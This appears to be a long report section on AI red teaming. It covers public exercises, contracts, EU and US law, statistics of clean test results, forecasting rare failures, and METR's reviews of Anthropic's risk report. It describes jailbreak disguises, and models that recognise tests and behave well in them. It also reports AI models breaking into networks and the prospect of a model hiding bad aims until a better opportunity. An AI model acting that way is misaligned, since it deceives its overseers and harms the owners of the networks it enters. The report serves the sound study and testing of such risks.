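The developer decides which version of a model each tester gets. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that are ready for the public, and it provides deeper access when it thinks an important safety question requires it. For GPT-5, it gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions both with and without safeguards. Where necessary, it also agreed to keep no record of the testers' data, which matters to organisations that want to keep their test questions private.

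### Inviting the public

The best-known public exercise is the 2023 competition at the hacker conference DEF CON, where participants had 50 minutes at a laptop to attack the models. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped organise it, counted 2,244 participants and more than 17,000 conversations, or about eight per person. People who attend a hacker conference are not typical of the public. In 50 minutes, they can find failures that an ordinary user might run into, but they are unlikely to develop the kind of universal jailbreak that takes experts hours or days.

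Humane Intelligence tried to reach a broader group the following year. From September to October 2024, it ran an online exercise with NIST that was open to any US resident aged 18 or over. Kennedy and colleagues report that 457 people enrolled. Participants attacked three language models in three settings. They tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors or plan nonsensical trips, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers.

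Spoilers pose little danger to the public, which makes them a sensible choice for a first attempt. The organisers could let strangers attack a model without teaching anybody to make a weapon, and most people can recognise a spoiler. The exercise tested whether ordinary people can make a model break its rules, but it can't show how they would do against the biological or cyber safeguards that governments worry about most.

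The organisers chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second round, held in person on 24–26 October 2024 at a conference on machine learning in information security. Four software owners submitted office tools built on generative AI, including one that turns text into video. The testers worked in two teams and looked for failures in six categories of risk. They also assessed whether NIST's list of generative AI risks was useful as a guide to attacking a product.

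Kennedy and colleagues also describe an exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority to look for cultural bias across nine countries and languages. They conclude that public exercises produce meaningful results and that other countries could copy them. Their paper better supports the claim that other countries could copy the exercises, since it describes their design and shows that hundreds of people will volunteer. It gives no success rates and does not compare the public's findings with those of an in-house team on the same models, so it does not show how much volunteers find that professionals miss.

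Microsoft is trying to bring in outsiders by funding them through the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which it announced in July 2026. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* describes gifts to 18 university labs on six continents, and a network of specialists who will join its red-teaming work where its own staff lack the right language, regional knowledge or technical background. Some of the labs study how attackers could manipulate or abuse AI systems, and others study how AI could help defenders.

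The university gifts don't require the labs to deliver results, so Microsoft can't direct the research towards its own products. The gifts also appear to be small. NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000. If the other 17 labs got the same, the total would be $450,000, less than a third of what Microsoft paid in that one edition of its bounty contest. A $25,000 gift may pay for some computing time or part of a student's salary, but not a standing team of testers. The specialist network may affect red teaming more, because its members will work on the systems directly.

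### The terms testers accept

OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors in November 2025. Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews their publications for accuracy and confidential information before it approves them. METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular have published reports on OpenAI models under this arrangement.

The contracts' broad definition of confidential information includes the output of any model version that OpenAI has not released by the time the assessor wants to publish, and anything the assessor discovered by using that version. An assessor can therefore publish a finding about a released version more easily than one about a version without safeguards, which the company may never release. Under one excerpt, most of the secrecy duties end after two years, except for trade secrets. The contract terms are also confidential,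 so these clauses are public only because OpenAI chose to reveal them.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since an assessor may learn about an unreleased product. OpenAI may also never have used its right to approve publications to block an embarrassing one. But readers see only the reports that OpenAI approved and can't tell whether there were others.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and some decline. It says payment never depends on the results. That removes the most direct incentive to test a model leniently, though assessors may still be lenient in the hope of getting more work. Ahmad and colleagues point out another possible conflict of interest. Many testers have their own research or businesses, and seeing a model before their competitors can give them an unfair advantage.

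People who test a product without an invitation have no contract that permits the testing. A company may close their accounts for breaking its terms of use, even if they report what they find. In 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that fear of suspension or legal action discourages independent research. They asked companies to promise to protect researchers who act in good faith.

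Researchers face a greater legal risk when they test agents. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers illegally, and the order contains no exception for researchers. Getting a chatbot to swear in one's own account is far from that offence, but a researcher testing a hacking agent could enter somebody else's network by mistake, as several AI companies did in 2026.

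Ahmad and colleagues warn that thinking like an attacker and reading harmful material can harm testers psychologically or make them less productive. They are especially concerned about testers from marginalised groups, who may have to read abuse aimed at people like themselves. They recommend giving testers mental health support and fair pay, and making sure they know what they are agreeing to.

They give no measurements of how often testers come to harm, and there is little evidence elsewhere. The crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' 2022 study generally enjoyed attacking the models. But they chose their own lines of attack and could stop when they liked, so their experience is a poor guide to that of an employee who spends every week checking a model's answers about child abuse.

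### The dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator also depends on people inside the company who can explain how its systems work. In October 2026, a dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely those people may talk.

OpenAI said on 9 October that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, includes both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not explain what they had done.

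The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was being dismissed for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate its models' break-in at Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers wrote that he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

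These accounts are partly compatible, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule while discussing safety, and the company can then truthfully say it punished the breach and not the opinion. Whether the punishment was fair depends on what the researchers shared and what the rules said, and neither side has made that public.

METR published its report on the Hugging Face incident in late August, before the firings, so they could not have affected it. The firings could affect the next investigation if employees become unsure what they may tell an evaluator. METR could then have all the access its contract specifies and still miss a problem because nobody told it where to look.

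### What European law requires

The EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to do this kind of testing. Under Article 55, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them with standardised, up-to-date methods, which includes "conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" to find and reduce those risks. A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most powerful models and could affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society across the EU.

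The EU AI Act does not define adversarial testing or red teaming. An annex on technical documentation mentions red teaming only as an example of adversarial testing. Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing, which version they must test, or a minimum number of hours. A company could run a set of old attacks overnight or hire experts for three months, and both would be adversarial testing in the ordinary sense. The requirement for state-of-the-art methods should rule out the first option, but regulators would have to decide what the state of the art is.

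The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. A later law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the Act's main rules for high-risk systems but did not change these dates, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* fills in some of the detail. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted its chapter on safety and security, which concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. The Commission released the code on 10 July 2025, according to CSET, and says most of the relevant companies have signed it.

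Companies that sign the code promise more than the Act's wording requires. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry, they commit to methods such as benchmarks, red teaming and studies of uplift, and to having independent outsiders evaluate their models. A company can skip the outside evaluation if it shows that a model is "similarly safe" to one that has already passed. This exemption saves companies from repeating months of work for a minor update, but similar models can have different weaknesses, as Franco found with Claude Fable 5 and 5.1.

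The code also uses "red-teaming" in its older sense. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes a separate commitment to frequent red-teaming to find gaps in a company's network and physical security. A company that signs the code may therefore need a second red team for this work, in addition to the one that attacks its model.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can demand documents, request access to a model and evaluate it. A company that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit responsible had 36 people. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation to have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With 36 people, the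 office could probably investigate one company closely, but for most models it will have to rely on the tests that companies report.

### What American law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. The Act doesn't define red teaming or require companies to do it. A developer that used no outside testers would have to disclose this but could still release its model.

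New York has also passed legislation on frontier models. The law firm Pillsbury wrote in June 2026 that a bipartisan draft in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, so companies could not be sure how long the state rules would last.

At the federal level, testing before release is voluntary. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies develop a secret benchmark of how well models can hack and set a threshold on it. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

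Unlike the 2023 order, which defined red teaming, the new one doesn't use the term. It requires agencies to measure what a model can do but doesn't mention testing whether anyone can get past the model's safeguards. Thirty days would be short for such a test, since AISI's work on OpenAI's protections in 2025 took months. The new order also covers only hacking, so a model poor at hacking but dangerously good at virology would not meet the definition.

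The order states that this part does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing a model. The government still has other powers over releases. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, the government imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5.

Outsiders know little about how the voluntary process works. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reports that the White House said on 3 August that the framework was final, but did not publish the document, the measures it uses or a starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government that month. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses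 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration then declined to hand over key documents.

The government has good reason to keep its test questions secret, but less reason to hide the rules of the process. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Liu proposes adding assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and staff and do not depend on money from AI companies. Adding them would take more time, but the government would still make the final decision.

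On 29 September, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed a second voluntary arrangement, an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on the model, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. The external reviewer has to assess whether the controls work, which could mean attacking the model or reading the internal team's reports. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no new legal requirements.

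The government's testing centre has become less visible. CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The story also cites two former officials, who said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

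CAISSI still publishes guidance on methods. On 24 November it asked for comments on a NIST draft about measuring uplift, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Better methods would help the companies and institutes that run these studies, but the public wouldn't learn from them how any particular model performed.

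## What do the results say about risk once a system is in use?

Readers still have to work out what a model's test results imply about its everyday use. A successful attack is more conclusive evidence than a failed one. If one attack gets a forbidden protocol out of a chatbot that explains laboratory protocols, the chatbot has a weakness, even if every later attack fails. If every attack fails, the chatbot may have no weakness, or the testers may not have tried the right prompt.

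A critic can show that a model is unsafe with one example. Showing that it is safe is harder, because the developer has to infer from failed attacks how the model would respond to attacks nobody has tried, and that always involves assumptions about who will use the model and how.

### What a clean result is worth

A run of failed attacks does limit how common a weakness can be, as long as the testers pick prompts at random from the same mix that the product will receive. If each trial has a chance *p* of producing a harmful reply, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is

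(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Setting this chance to 5% gives the rule of three, which FAR.AI used. The upper bound is then roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 trials with no harmful reply, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%.

At a rate of 0.1%, though, a million uses would produce 1,000 harmful replies. The real number might be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two. The tester would need about three million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure per million uses.

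The bound also holds only if the judge is perfect and the prompts are unrelated. If the judge misses 23.6% of real successes, as FAR.AI's judges did, the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.13%. Repetitive prompts can raise it much more. If the 3,000 prompts are 150 rewordings of each of 20 ideas, and every idea works either in all its wordings or in none, the test amounts to 20 trials and the failure rate could be as high as 14%.

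The bound is close to useless against an attacker who chooses the prompt. Suppose one prompt in ten million contains a disguise that gets past the chatbot's safeguards every time. Testers who draw 3,000 prompts at random have a 0.03% chance of hitting it, so they will almost certainly report no failures. The failure rate on random prompts really is far below their bound of 0.1%, but an attacker who finds the disguise will succeed on every attempt, as will anyone who copies it from a forum.

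Rare failures are hard to count even after they happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search for break-ins by Claude models missed the fourth incident because the company overlooked a group of tests that also had internet access.

The first search found three incidents in 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000, and the wider search found four in 481 million, or about one in 120 million. The wider search's rate is so low largely because most of its transcripts probably gave the model no chance to reach a real network. That rate is therefore not useful for judging how Claude behaves when it does have that chance.

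### Predicting the worst prompt

Two prompts that both failed may have very different chances of succeeding on another try, so recording only whether each prompt succeeded loses information. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. They used these probabilities to predict failures that had not yet appeared in testing.

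The method starts with a few hundred or a thousand prompts and an estimate of each one's elicitation probability. The researchers then take the ten highest and look at how quickly the probability rises towards the top of the list. Statistical theory about extreme values suggests that the rise often follows a regular pattern, which in simplified form is

−log *p* = *c* / *n*ᵏ.

Here *p* is the elicitation probability of the worst prompt one would expect among *n* prompts, and *c* and *k* are numbers chosen to fit the ten worst prompts in the test. Once *c* and *k* are fixed, anyone can calculate *p* for a much larger *n*.

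The table shows an imaginary case in which a tester finds that the worst prompt in 100 works once in 10,000 tries and the worst in 1,000 works once in 1,000 tries. On the logarithmic scale, the value falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9, and the forecast assumes that it falls by a quarter again with every further tenfold increase in prompts.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the worst one works on a single try |
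|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% (from the test) |
| 1,000 | 0.1% (from the test) |
| 10,000 | 0.6% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 2% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 5% (forecast) |

A tester who had sent each of the 1,000 prompts once would probably have seen no failures at all.

Jones and colleagues found that the total risk from many prompts could be high even when no single prompt worked often. If a developer's customers send 100,000 prompts that each have a one in 100,000 chance of working, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. The formula is the same as for repeated attempts, except that each attempt can have its own probability.

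To check the forecasts, the researchers had a Claude model without refusal training write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They drew small samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts, forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecast with the actual result. The forecast was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts rather than just the worst ones. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they give a developer false confidence.

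Some of the method's forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so the forecast and actual probabilities differed by less than two percentage points on average.

These figures mostly concern the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate with little computation from the model's word probabilities. That probability excludes every other wording of the same answer. In a smaller but more realistic experiment, they sampled at least 100 full replies to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale word. The forecasts were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time, which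 is a decent result.

Jones and colleagues also applied the method to models that nobody was attacking. They wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant, such as one for sales or medical advice, and asked the model multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by five percentage points on average. But developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the sample have made the bad answer more likely than a good one. In those cases the method was only slightly better than the simpler one, with an average error of 14 points instead of 18.

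The method's main assumption is that the prompts in the test come from the same source as the prompts in use. That is plausible for accidents, since a developer can sample last month's traffic to predict next month's, but much less plausible for attacks. Real attackers change their approach after a refusal, whereas the prompts in the experiments came from a model that did not receive the target's replies. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest studying how accurate the forecasts remain when the prompts change.

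The forecasts also covered at most a thousandfold increase in scale. The researchers think the method could extend to billions of prompts, but they lacked the resources to test this. The ten prompts that determine the curve may not include the kind that causes the worst failures.

### From hours of effort to an estimate of harm

For deliberate misuse, it may be more useful to ask how many people would put in the effort to make an attack succeed than how often attacks succeed. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could answer that question. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. The paper's example concerns an imaginary company whose model, without safeguards, could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less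 than $30,000) cause large-scale harm.

Experts write a set of requests that such a person would need the model to answer. Paid red teamers then try to get answers past the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each red teamer has gotten the model to fulfill after each hour of work. Graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the model would give without safeguards).

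The company tells the red teamers when it would have banned their accounts and adds time to their totals, but it doesn't ban them, because that would slow the search for weaknesses. A separate team finds out how long a banned user would need to get a new account past the identity checks, and the company uses that to decide how much time to add.

The result is a curve of time spent against requests answered. Clymer and colleagues combine it with experts' estimates in what they call an uplift model. The expected harm in a year is

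*a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*,

where *a* is the number of serious attempts, *D* is the average damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success for someone who spends time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to spend. Safeguards don't change what a novice can eventually achieve in this model. They increase the time it takes, so that more people give up first.

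Suppose 50 novices a year make a serious attempt. With an unprotected chatbot, 20 days of work gives a 10% chance of success, and 30% of the novices would persist that long. The expected number of successes is 50 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 1.5 a year. The red team finds that getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 40 days. If 3% of novices would persist for 60 days, the expected number falls to 0.15 a year. If 0.05 successes a year would be expected without any chatbot, releasing the protected one adds 0.1 a year. The developer multiplies this increase by the damage per success and compares the result with a limit set in advance.

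The example also shows why an expert's time to a first jailbreak is hard to interpret. AISI needed about seven hours to break one well-defended model. Another seven hours would hardly deter someone prepared to spend 20 days on a weapon, and if the jailbreak is universal, later requests take almost no extra time. The safeguard helps mainly because most novices couldn't do in seven hours what AISI's specialists did.

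Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model and write that some are false, though a developer could choose all of them to err on the side of caution. One is that attempts are independent, which is false once someone posts a jailbreak that everyone can use. Another is that people would ask a protected model the same questions in the same order as an unprotected one.

The weakest assumption is that experts can supply the numbers that red teaming doesn't measure. Nobody has good data on how many novices try to cause a catastrophe each year or how long they persist. If the true number of attempts is ten times the experts' guess, the expected harm is ten times as high, however carefully the red team worked. In the written safety case, the only evidence for several of the most important claims is "Expert assessment". Clymer and colleagues call their model "a toy model with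 highly uncertain parameters" but think it is more useful than no model.

Some of the uncertainty cancels out if the developer only compares the risk with and without the safeguards. In the example, the safeguards reduce the number of successes tenfold whether 50 people try or 5,000. This comparison still depends on how persistent people are, but not on how many attempts there are or how much damage each would do. The model is therefore better for deciding whether a new safeguard is worth having than for showing that the total risk is acceptable.

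Clymer and colleagues allow for the possibility that a safeguard could fail after release. In their argument, the developer keeps paying red teamers after release, lets them search forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and promises to fix a dangerous weakness or restrict the model within a month. In one simulation, risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. But the three months come from example settings, and the argument doesn't work for harms that need only a few answers or a few days, because they could happen before the developer responds.

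The safety case also depends on the model behaving in use as it did in the test. Clymer and colleagues argued in 2025 that models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing, and that even a model with bad aims was unlikely to help amateur weapon-makers. The first argument needs rechecking for every new model, because some models have since become good at recognising tests.

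### The charge of security theatre

Most companies publish nothing as explicit as a safety case. They announce that they red teamed a model, describe some of what they found and release the model. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that presenting red teaming as an answer to every possible risk verges on security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer.

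The researchers examined six exercises whose results were at least partly public: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on two versions of Claude, and the public competition at DEF CON. All six found harmful or risky behaviour, and none led a company to decide against release. The public results included specific examples for only half of the exercises and the full monetary cost for none. It was often unclear whether the developer had fixed the problems. The researchers warn that red teaming could become "an approval-stamping process".

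They also surveyed 104 research papers. About two-thirds looked only at what the researchers call dissentive risks, where people disagree about what counts as harmful, such as hate speech or violent images. Another 19 looked only at risks that almost everyone would consider unacceptable, such as leaking private information. The researchers think the field's effort is misdirected, although some of their examples are debatable. For instance, they class bomb-making instructions as dissentive, partly because similar material is on Wikipedia.

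The researchers found no exercise that stopped a release, but they chose cases from public reports, and a company that quietly cancelled a model would probably not have published a report. A developer that finds a weakness and repairs it has also used red teaming as intended, even if it then releases the model. However, a test can inform the decision to release a model only if some result would have changed that decision. The researchers propose questions for testers to answer before the test, including what level of risk is acceptable. Writing down that level beforehand would make it much easier to refute the charge that red teaming is theatre.

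There are recent signs that bad results can change a company's plans. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after that year's incidents of models misbehaving. Several of those incidents happened during tests.

The Carnegie Mellon researchers are also less hostile to red teaming than the phrase "security theatre" suggests. Every exercise they examined revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want red teaming to continue alongside audits and other evaluations, with published rules about what a report must include.

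OpenAI also makes modest claims for red teaming, and told NIST in a letter that the method can't quantify a risk on its own. This counters the criticism that developers believe red teaming proves safety. The complaint that other people take it as proof still stands, because a customer who reads that experts spent months attacking a product is unlikely to look up the letter.

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming began as a way to question a plan, and that AI companies have reduced it to looking for flaws in a finished model. A model can pass every test and still be part of a product that fails because of the people, software and incentives around it.

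They propose red teaming at two levels. The micro level is the familiar testing of the model, and the macro level covers seven stages of a system's life, from first idea to retirement. At the start, a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all and what the system must never do. During design, it would look at how people might rely on the system too much, and whether anyone could spot and correct a failure. For the protocol chatbot, such a team might discover that support staff restore banned accounts whenever a customer complains, which no list of jailbreaks would include.

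Later events support the point about systems. For example, misconfigured tests let Anthropic's models reach the internet, and AISI found moderation gaps in OpenAI's product settings.

The proposal makes the already vague term "red teaming" even broader. If red teaming includes asking whether a product should exist, it overlaps with much of what managers, lawyers and safety engineers already do. A broad review that finds no problems with a plan does not show that there are none, and the same limit applies to narrow tests. Majumdar and colleagues accept that no amount of testing before release can reveal every problem, and they recommend continued monitoring afterwards.

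### What METR was willing to conclude

In August 2026 Anthropic published an argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models was low, and METR reviewed parts of it. One part concerns misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that part on a chain of claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour generally is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support the second. Anthropic judges such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based separately on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their behaviour.

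Four pieces of modest evidence can together support a strong conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. If models recognise tests and behave well in them, both the current model's test results and the record of earlier models could look better than they should. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that models may notice tests more often than it believes.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards or on its success in giving the models good aims. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Examples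 that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to believe its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

The reviewers' reasoning avoids the hardest problem in testing, which is judging a model's aims. Mistakes about those aims matter less if the model could not carry out a catastrophe even if it tried. But a conclusion that one model lacks this ability may not hold for the next. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an earlier attempt by Anthropic to extend its assessment to future models within a stated range. An argument from limited ability can support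 such an extension only until a model becomes substantially more capable.

Evaluators are also finding it harder to show that a model's abilities are limited. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had evaluated, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities from these tasks alone. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment was based partly on past trends and a little extra information from Anthropic, and partly on the model's mistakes, such as misreading subtle instructions and choosing poor measures of success.

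In its earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR also relied on the model's clean record in public use. Public use is a far larger and more realistic sample than any test, but the record includes only harms that somebody notices. A model waiting for a better opportunity to cause harm would have the same clean record as a safe one.

Cotra, who writes about AI risk, argues that outsiders cannot properly verify companies' claims about losing control of AI unless companies state them in a standard form that evidence could confirm or refute. She notes that companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. She thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even for the next few months.

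METR had much more information for its next review of the August report, which concerned the danger of AI speeding up AI research. Anthropic gave it a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. It also concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
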